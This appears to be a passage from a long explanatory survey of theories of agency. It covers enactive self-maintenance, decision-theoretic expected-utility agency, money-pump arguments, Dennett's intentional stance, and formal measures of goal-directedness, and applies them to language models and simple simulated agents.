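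They give three examples of systems that depend on information to different degrees. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to have crumbled a year later. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air, but moving it to another stretch of warm sea makes little difference to it over the next hour. Birds that store food depend on information much more. Moving them to random places makes their memories of where they hid the food useless, and more of them die within the year. The river presumably depends on information about as little as the hurricane does.

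To measure survival, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a viability function V, a number for how far a system still exists at a given time. They use the negative of the entropy H of the system's state, so the value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = H(scrambled) − H(actual)

with everything measured at a chosen later time. Entropy is a reasonable stand-in because only a minute share of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate of about one in 2^46,000,000. A system whose state has become very uncertain is therefore very unlikely to be alive.

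One example is a simulated forager on a line of five places. The food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the forager's internal state specifies the food's location exactly, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits of information. The forager starts in the middle, moves toward the food and eats once it is within one place of it. If it goes too long without eating, it falls into a disordered "death" state from which it almost never returns. Scrambling all the information about the food's location lowers the forager's viability after five steps by about 22.1 bits.

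However, the forager doesn't need all of that information. If the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, the forager can eat at once, so it makes no difference which of the three it is. The forager only needs to distinguish "1", "2 to 4" and "5", which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. That distinction carries about 1.37 bits, so roughly 60 per cent of the information matters to the forager's survival. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) reports a similar pattern in another foraging model, where information can be removed without harm down to a threshold, below which every lost bit affects the forager's ability to persist.

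Kolchinsky and Wolpert also measure information that a system gathers over time, such as the bacterium's repeated readings of its surroundings, by scrambling the flow of information at every step. In their account, the information used by the mutant that swims away from food has negative value, because the mutant would live longer without it.

The scientist still chooses the viability function, so the standard does not come entirely from the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that such a function applies to any physical system, and that a system must continue to exist to achieve nearly any goal anyone might ascribe to it. They accept that low entropy does not guarantee that the same thing has survived, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

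A high score also does not show that a system maintains itself. Suppose a company keeps a weather-forecasting program only as long as its forecasts are good. If someone scrambled the program's information about the weather, the company would delete the program within the year, so that information has survival value. But the company maintains the program, much as the mother keeps the kitten warm.

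### The argument that language models are automata

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and concludes that the models are not agents.

Barandiaran and Almendros's premise about individuality is that an agent must produce itself, or at least sustain itself. People train a language model, house it and supply its power, and running it does not change its weights. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say which thing the agent would be. It might be the text being processed, the weights that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

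Barandiaran and Almendros assume that a system has norms of its own only if it risks falling apart unless it acts in the right ways. A language model runs no such risk. Engineers choose its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and this function plays no part in the model's later operation. Barandiaran and Almendros do see traces of purpose in what a model writes, because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from, and later training keeps its output within limits that people find sensible. As evidence that the model has no norms of its own, they point out that it can often find its mistakes when asked but never does so unprompted.

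This evidence is weaker than it was because, as Barandiaran and Almendros themselves observe, developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But a model that corrects itself may still be using a standard that came from its training. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related claim that language models have no standards of success of their own and depend on external signals to evaluate their output.

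Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models less severely on interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, which keeps no internal state between steps, and they compare its operation to something rolling down a slope. But they concede that each piece of output becomes part of the next input, so the model partly reshapes the slope as it goes. Adding stored memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and exchanges with other models increases the asymmetry further. A language-model agent is therefore closer than a bare model to being the source of its actions. This doesn't change the conclusion, because all three conditions are necessary.

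Barandiaran and Almendros classify language models as automata, systems that carry out operations without human intervention but cannot define their own identity or norms. They call something an action if its purpose comes from the agent and an operation if its purpose comes from outside, so writing a summary is an action when a person does it and an operation when a language model does. Enactive writers still hold this view. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), for example, describes language models as lacking true linguistic agency.

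Anyone who accepts the conditions has good reason to accept the conclusion, at least for a bare model, so a defender of machine agency does better to reject a condition. Functionalists reject the demand for self-production. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, so it does not matter who made a system or who keeps it running. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference from the same forecast and tell a person to bring one. They also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who requires only that an agent be able to perform actions without outside control, and who describes systems like ChatGPT as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros object that this is too liberal, because not every output is an action. Stumbling into a bicycle because the wind pushed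 you, unlike reaching for it, is not an action.

The difference between acting and stumbling may not lie in self-production, and the objection doesn't show that it does. Nurses and machines keep a patient on a ventilator alive, but she acts when she dictates a letter. Enactive writers can reply that her cells still rebuild themselves, and that dictating helps sustain the network formed by her habits and concerns. Even so, a system can evidently depend on others for its survival and still be an agent, so needing people to run its servers doesn't disqualify a language model. The stronger argument against counting the model as an agent is that nothing it does helps keep it running.

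### Whose goals are a machine's goals?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, define basic agency as goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They count a bacterium as an agent because it pursues survival. They conclude that the goal-directedness of neural networks is more apparent than real, because designers have specified the outcomes that these systems optimise. They leave open whether future machines could have basic agency, even without consciousness.

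One reply is that the bacterium did not choose its goals either. Natural selection shaped its tendency to swim toward sugar, much as training shapes a model's tendencies. If a goal that came from outside a system cannot be the system's own, then no organism has goals of its own. Designers have intentions and evolution does not, but a goal that someone intended can still be the system's own. Breeders deliberately selected sheepdogs for herding, and the urge to herd still belongs to the dog.

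Enactive writers have a better answer that leaves history out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look at how a system works now, whatever its origin. On their approach, sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it, and the same would be true of a bacterium that a laboratory assembled yesterday. They contrast this with theories that ground meaning in evolution, on which a small black spot in a frog's field of vision means a fly because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors.

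This answer allows the bacterium to count as an agent, but it also means that having a designer is no longer evidence against a machine's agency. If history is irrelevant, a machine's goals could be its own even though an engineer supplied them, as long as the machine's continued existence depended on pursuing them. Formosa and colleagues' conclusion about present systems may still be right, but it needs the enactive condition on norms to support it.

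Some researchers have looked for a standard that depends on the machine instead of a task. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose empowerment, which would make what a robot seeks depend on its own body and sensors. This is probably not enough on the 2009 account, because a robot that rolls into a corner loses some of its empowerment without any threat to the processes that make it up.

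### Self-maintenance without metabolism

The 2009 definition does not mention chemistry, and Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They suggest habits as another possible basis for agency. A habit partly sustains itself, because each performance makes the next more likely, and disuse weakens the habit.

A computer simulation makes this idea concrete by connecting a simple robot's sensors and motors to an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium". The medium records the combinations of sensing and moving that the robot passes through and steers it back along familiar paths. Repeated paths grow stronger, and the others fade. Some of the resulting patterns of behaviour sustain themselves and adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them continue. These patterns are arguably autonomous individuals in the sense of the 2009 definition.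 The agent would then be the pattern of behaviour rather than the robot's body, and the pattern would end if the robot stopped repeating it.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) turns enactive ideas about language into an engineering specification. It requires an artificial system to have a body whose current state changes what the system can perceive and do, to take part in exchanges that more than one participant regulates, and to be precarious. By this standard, language agents without bodies meet only the second requirement.

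An artificial system might also need money the way an animal needs food. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to the model reduced a budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. The agents also wrote files describing themselves and their policies, which the software fed back to them each time they woke. With a fixed starting balance of 600 dollars, no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, and the researchers then paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. Late in the run, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for 5 dollars.

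Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their system produces itself, and they acknowledge that its survival still depends on the allowance. An agent that runs out of money stops, but it does not decay as a starved bacterium does, and someone could restart it from the same files. Its existence depends on its earnings only because the people running it choose to enforce the budget.

### The "Artificial Id" experiment

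In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) asks whether useful behaviour can arise in an artificial system whose controller has been given no goal. The "id", a term borrowed from psychoanalysis, is a proposed component that would determine whether an AI agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing, while a language model did the reasoning. The experiment tests only a small part of this proposal.

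Shkolnikov built a simulated dish in which a body moves among sources that its sensors can detect, one of which is food. A simple controller with twenty adjustable numbers and a weak built-in push toward a rough estimate of the food's position together steer the body. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's lifetime runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward or any information about its remaining lifetime. Controllers that stay near food last longer and so leave more copies.

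Shkolnikov ran each set-up three times and measured the share of time the population spent near food. When the built-in push was already fairly accurate, the populations settled on a constant backward push that happened to hold the body just inside the feeding area, and they did not learn to use their sensors. Shkolnikov then made the estimate of the food's position out of date, so that no constant push could score above 0.405. This time the populations learned to use the food signal and scored 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856, compared with 0.674 for a controller Shkolnikov designed by hand.

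In another test, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food signal halfway through. Populations that could no longer mutate fell below 0.01 because their controllers now steered away from the food. Populations that kept mutating, and also inherited the size of their mutations, recovered to above 0.405 in all three runs. When Shkolnikov instead moved the food to the other source, the mutating populations scored 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715, and the non-mutating ones scored 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198.

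The results support the limited claim that a rule about what persists can produce useful behaviour that nobody specified. Shkolnikov acknowledges that the rule still acts as a standard of fitness for the population. Three runs are too few to compare methods of adaptation reliably. No individual controller learned anything or tried to preserve itself, so Shkolnikov ascribes agency only to the whole process, the changing population together with the lasting body. The experiment did not connect the controller to a language model, or test planning, tool use or persistence across tasks.

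The process also does not meet the 2009 definition. The body lasts through every change of controller, but it never needs food and repairs nothing. Food matters only because, under a rule Shkolnikov wrote, it slows the controller's clock.

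## Agents as systems that choose the best expected outcome

In decision theory, a system is an agent if its choices match those of someone who has consistent preferences among outcomes, estimates how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, and takes the option with the best expected outcome. It does not matter where the system's goals came from or whether pursuing them keeps the system in existence.

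The last phrase has an exact meaning. A utility is a number for how much the chooser prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o given act A, and U(o) is the utility of o, then

EU(A) = the sum over all outcomes o of P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with nothing to carry has a utility of 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take it.

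When a system acts many times, the outcome can be the whole run, and the run's utility is often the discounted sum of its rewards. But the definition requires only one choice, and the outcome need not feed back to the chooser, so a machine that chooses once and then ceases to exist can qualify as an agent. Similarly, the queen who poisons the king can maximise her expected utility even if a guard kills her at once, because she prefers the outcome in which the king dies.

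### From preferences to utilities

It may seem that an observer would have to look inside a system to find its utilities. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences are enough. They considered preferences among gambles, where a gamble gives each of several outcomes a certain probability. *VNM Theorem* lists their four axioms, which in plain words are:

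- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a chooser that prefers A to B still prefers A when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing C.

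If a chooser's preferences obey all four, there is a utility function such that the chooser prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The best outcome is given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. For the walker above, carrying an umbrella in the dry is as good as an even chance of the best or the worst outcome, so its utility on this scale is 0.5.

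The best choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a second set of utilities, 8, 4 and 2, which ranks the three outcomes in the same order. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so a walker with these utilities should leave it. For this second walker, leaving the umbrella is better whenever the chance of dry weather is above one in three, while for the first the chance must be above one in two. The actual chance is 0.4, so the first walker should take the umbrella.

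Only the scale and zero point of the utilities are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any choice, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. Choices alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that one machine wants something twice as much as another does.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with known odds. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* distinguishes such choices under risk from choices under uncertainty, where the chooser does not know the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty in the 1950s. He started from preferences among acts, where an act has a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize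 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if preferences among acts meet a longer list of conditions, they determine a single set of probabilities as well as a utility function. These probabilities represent the chooser's degrees of belief, so they may be badly wrong.

### What the theorems show about a system

The theorems concern preferences, not the process that produces them. Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010) states that a chooser that obeys the axioms will "behave as if" it maximised expected utility. The robot vacuum cleaner in the two-square world follows a table with three lines. If that table is the best policy for keeping the squares clean, the robot behaves as an expected-utility maximiser would, although it contains no utilities or probabilities and makes no comparisons. Conversely, a program that multiplies stored utilities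 by probabilities may break the axioms if it makes arithmetic mistakes.

The theorems also do not show that any particular system obeys the axioms, and this is hard to establish by observing the system. The axioms cover preferences among all possible gambles, including many that the system will never face. A thermostat responds to temperatures, but it is not clear that it prefers a certain 18 degrees to an even chance of 15 or 21, so someone who attributes a complete set of preferences to it is assuming most of them.

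Requiring agents to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory without exception would also be too strict, because it would exclude human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real-life situations. A usable criterion must allow a system to pursue the best expected outcome imperfectly, and the theorems do not measure how far it can fall short and still count as an agent.

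### The money pump

Decision theorists have an argument that breaking the axioms is a defect. It is simplest for cyclic preferences. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case by enough to pay 1 coin for the item it prefers. It starts with A and 10 coins. It pays a trader 1 coin to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now has A again, but only 7 coins. The trader can repeat the exchanges, which is why philosophers call the chooser a money pump.

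Preferences of this kind can arise naturally. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, this person prefers the one with less sugar. But three lumps taste noticeably sweeter than one, and the person has a sweet tooth, so they prefer three lumps to one.

A chooser that foresees the whole series of offers can escape this simple pump by reasoning backward from the last trade. If it held B, it would pay to get A back, so trading C for B would eventually leave it with A and two fewer coins. It prefers to keep C, so it makes only the first trade, paying once for something it prefers to what it had.

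Even this chooser loses money in a different series of offers. It starts with A, and the trader first offers to end the bargaining and let it keep A for 1 coin. If it refuses, the trader offers B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, C in exchange for A. The chooser knows that it would accept C at the last stage, so at the second stage it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Its first choice is therefore between getting B and paying 1 coin to keep A, and it pays. Yet it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that when every recommended move in a pump ends the bargaining, the argument does not have to assume that a chooser would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational move.

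*Money-Pump Arguments* offers similar pumps against preferences that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but finds only an approximate one for continuity.

All of these arguments require a single chooser throughout. In the simple pump, the same chooser must make all three trades with the same preferences and bear the total loss. If three different machines made one trade each, each would get something it preferred at a price it was willing to pay, and none would lose 3 coins. In the pump with foresight, the chooser pays only once, but it pays because of what it would do later, so it too must be a system that could face the later offers. A machine that makes one choice and then ceases to exist cannot be exploited in either way. Such a machine can still meet the definition of a decision-theoretic agent, but the best-known argument for the axioms gives it no reason to obey them.

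Memory raises a related difficulty. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what is still reachable, not on what has already happened. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this rules out a natural defence, which is to choose a plan by its final result and stick to it. "Memoryless" slightly overstates the assumption, since the chooser may remember everything as long as the past gives it no reason to choose differently. But a system that records its losses and refuses to trade in a circle would avoid the simple pump without changing its preferences among A, B and C.

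### Why a rock maximises utility

A more basic objection is that the definition excludes nothing. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's version of this objection. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed.

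The construction takes one line. Let a history be a complete record of what a system does and what happens around it. Then define

U(h) = 1 if the system does in h what it in fact does, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function assigns its maximum value, 1, to every history in which a rock lies on a hillside. The rock lies there in every history that can actually come about, so it achieves the maximum expected utility. A robot that twitches at random intervals also maximises expected utility under a utility function built from its twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accordingly concludes that consistency in the decision theorist's sense is compatible with any observed history.

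The same trick works for the victim of the money pump. If it assigns 1 to the history in which it trades in a circle and loses 3 coins, then that history is exactly what it wanted. *Money-Pump Arguments* warns that if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, any sequence of choices can be rational, because "A" and "A when I could have kept it for free" become different outcomes. It proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Applying this rule requires a view about what it is reasonable to care about. We have such views about people, but it is much less obvious what it would be reasonable for a rock or a neural network to care about.

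The theorem is still true, and it has content when the outcomes are fixed in advance, because many patterns of choice then break its axioms. But an observer who can choose the outcomes after seeing the behaviour can describe any system as maximising expected utility. Forbidding utilities that mention the system's own actions is not enough to prevent this, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every action optimal and so also fits any system.

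In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah's conclusion. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments do show a pressure toward it in advanced AI. But a pressure on how systems develop does not show which systems are already agents. To identify those, the definition needs another condition that distinguishes a real goal from the rock's artificial one.

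### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett ascribes beliefs and goals wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. He distinguishes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is made. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, ask what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do what it believes will get it what it wants.

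A rock does not count as an agent if we require the utility function we assign it to predict its behavior. We can write down a function that rewards the rock for lying still only once we know that it will lie still, so the function predicts nothing. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a thrown stone "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper replaces Dennett's game-playing computer with a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks a move straight from the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a vast list of weights,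 but "it wants to win at Go" is short, and we can infer a good deal about its moves from it.

The AlphaGo network has no memory or lookahead and chooses each move in a single reaction to the position. People are still strongly inclined to take the intentional stance toward it. On Dennett's view, then, a system can have goals without acting over a long period or deliberating internally.

Dennett's condition is difficult to apply because "predicts well" depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the motion of every particle would gain nothing from the intentional stance, even when predicting people. The condition also sets no threshold for how much better a prediction has to be, so it doesn't determine whether the thermostat counts as an agent.

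### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into a calculation. They start with a record of a system's inputs and outputs, a set of "device" descriptions and a set of "agent" descriptions. A device description maps inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes a best action for reaching it, with some rate of error. Every description has a prior weight, and each set as a whole gives the record some probability. If M_g is the probability under the agent descriptions and M_d the probability under the device descriptions, and the observer initially thinks the two equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

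P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device reacts only to what is in the next cell and to its own last move, which leaves 24 situations and about 10^14 possible rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

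| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
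| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The difference of 6.85 in the second row means that the agent description is about 940 times as probable as the device description. The third row shows that even a quite inefficient system can count as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there.

The path that changes direction matters for systems that run for a long time. Orseau and colleagues got 30.30 by letting the agent descriptions switch goals occasionally, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Without switches, the figure rises to 92.14, and the device description wins. Whether the path counts as the work of an agent or a device therefore depends on whether the observer assumes that agents can switch goals.

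The method has other weaknesses. It gives random movement a 0.92 probability of being a device because it offers only two options and neither fits. The balloons also make the problem easy, since the rock's artificial utility function is not on the list of goals. When Orseau and colleagues consider all computable goals, they give complicated ones less weight, which penalises a goal that merely lists what the system does. But in one version everything may look like an agent, because planning adds nothing to the complexity of an agent description, while a device description has to specify every response. They compensate by penalising complicated goals twice as heavily. This may be sensible, but the verdict then depends partly on a number the observer chose to get reasonable verdicts. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses the same Bayesian comparison but samples policies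 more crudely, and describes the earlier definition as more elegant in its appendix.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, test for consistency instead of prediction. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the chooser cannot see the state directly and has to infer it from observations. The test takes a complete description of a machine, including its internal states, how each input changes them, and what output each state produces. It also takes a POMDP and a dictionary that translates every internal state into a belief, a set of probabilities for the POMDP's hidden states.

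Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent if the machine meets two conditions. First, whenever an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the belief corresponding to the new state must be what Bayes' rule gives from the previous belief and that input. Second, each internal state must produce the output that is optimal, in the POMDP, for someone with the corresponding belief.

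Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. In the dictionary, m stands for the probability the machine assigns to hidden state 1. Suppose m is 0, which means certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine outputs 1, and in the POMDP this action leads to each hidden state with probability 1/2. The machine then receives an input whose probability is 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. Bayes' rule gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 for hidden state 1, and the machine's own rule also moves m from 0 to 0.25. The two rules agree for every m, and the outputs match a solution that Edward Sondik published in 1978.

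The approach's strength is that it considers the machine's inner workings, so different beliefs can fit two machines with the same outputs. It also allows a machine to reason consistently from a false picture of the world, because the POMDP need not match the real surroundings. However, it requires Bayes' rule to hold exactly, which excludes any system that only approximates the rule, presumably including every animal.

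The triviality objection also applies to this test, because any machine whose present state and input determine its next state can pass it. Let the hidden state of the POMDP be a copy of the machine's own state, and let the dictionary translate each state into certainty about that copy. The beliefs then update correctly. If the reward is 1 for the output that the machine actually gives in each state and 0 for any other, every output the machine gives is optimal. Even a rock passes, as a machine with one state and one output. Biehl and Virgo could accept this, since they define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, and some interpretations are less interesting than others. But someone who wants to know whether a given machine is an agent still needs a rule for excluding the uninteresting ones.

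### Measuring goal-directedness

The most developed attempt to supply such a rule is a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They share Dennett's view that goals are worth ascribing when they help to predict behaviour. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. Calculating it requires the system's decisions, a candidate utility function, and a model of the environment or at least the ability to try out policies in it.

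A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a system might pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success and, for each, take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / the sum over all options d′ of exp(β × EU(d′, s))

When β is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the best option. MEG is the average log probability that the best-fitting of these policies assigns to the system's actions, minus the average log probability that random choice assigns to them.

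Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves toward it with a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MacDermott and colleagues count systematic avoidance as equally strong evidence that the cheese matters to the mouse.

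The rock scores 0, provided we choose the right variables, because it has no options and because the measure is always 0 for a utility function that the system cannot affect. The function that gives every outcome the same value also yields 0, since it predicts nothing beyond chance. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world. For the same reason, they think it would tell us little to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes.

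The highest possible goal-directedness score is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options, so one choice between two options can score at most 0.69 and a hundred such choices at most about 69. A system that chooses only once can be goal-directed, but it can provide very little evidence of it. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the system is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for its outcome.

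They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent walks along a cliff to reach a goal and the wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell toward 0. In another test, they kept the agent optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to four. Its score for that goal fell, because many policies would reach an easy goal anyway. When they instead searched for the goal that best fit the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal. MEG measures how much evidence behaviour provides for a goal, so an agent that pursues an easy goal perfectly can still get a low score.

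Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such number can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are fairly weak. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other, and MEG gives every mouse a score of 0. That score seems right because the behaviour contains no evidence either way, though they object that it makes all mice equally goal-directed. Their more serious complaint is that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it, but they describe a remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which first tests what a system can do and then compares its performance with the best that those abilities allow.

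Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and in an ordinary maze all three goals predict the same movements. The problem gets harder if two mice compete for the cheese, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system, so the result depends on the observer's choice of model.

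MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. If the cheese always lies beside a lamp, "go to the lamp" predicts where the mouse goes as well as "go to the cheese" does, and watching the mouse in that maze cannot distinguish the two. They suggest that an intervention might, such as moving the lamp and seeing whether the mouse follows it.

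## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. This definition depends entirely on experiments that test what a system would do if things were different, such as moving a lamp to see whether a mouse follows it. The idea is that agents act for reasons, so they would act differently if they knew that those reasons no longer held. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

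Kenton and colleagues think that tests based only on a record of behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues' test, could mistake this rock for an agent because its result is perfect. Their own definition also works for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because it depends only on whether the system would have chosen differently if the options had different effects.

The definition does not require an action's effects to last or to affect the system itself. A queen who poisons the king would not have moved her hand if she had known that the cup held only water, so she qualifies as an agent even if a guard kills her immediately afterward. Her dying twitch would not qualify her, because it would have happened whatever its effects.

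### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

Three ordinary variables describe a single trial. D is the mouse's choice, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. D affects X, and X affects U. A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and a mouse that chooses to go left gets it with probability 0.3.

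Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for U is the chance of the cheese being on each side, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy.

An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Placing the mouse on the left square in one trial changes X, but the ice stays the same, so the mouse has nothing to adapt to. To intervene on the mechanism, the experimenter makes the same change to the ice in every trial, lets the mouse learn over many trials, and then observes the policy it settles on.

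Suppose the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. Setting off to the right then gets the cheese with a probability of only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will learn to set off to the left and usually slide to the right. It will also learn to go left if the ice instead stays as it was and the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten. In both cases, a change in how the world works changes the mouse's policy.

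### Finding the decision and the utility

The method turns experiments like these into a graph. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes. For the mouse, this gives arrows from D to X and from X to U, and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also gives arrows from the other two mechanisms, the ice and the cheese, to the policy.

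The experimenter then looks for "terminal" arrows, which show what a system pursues for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if both of these hold:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter stops W from affecting any other ordinary variable.
- V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter stops V from affecting any other ordinary variable.

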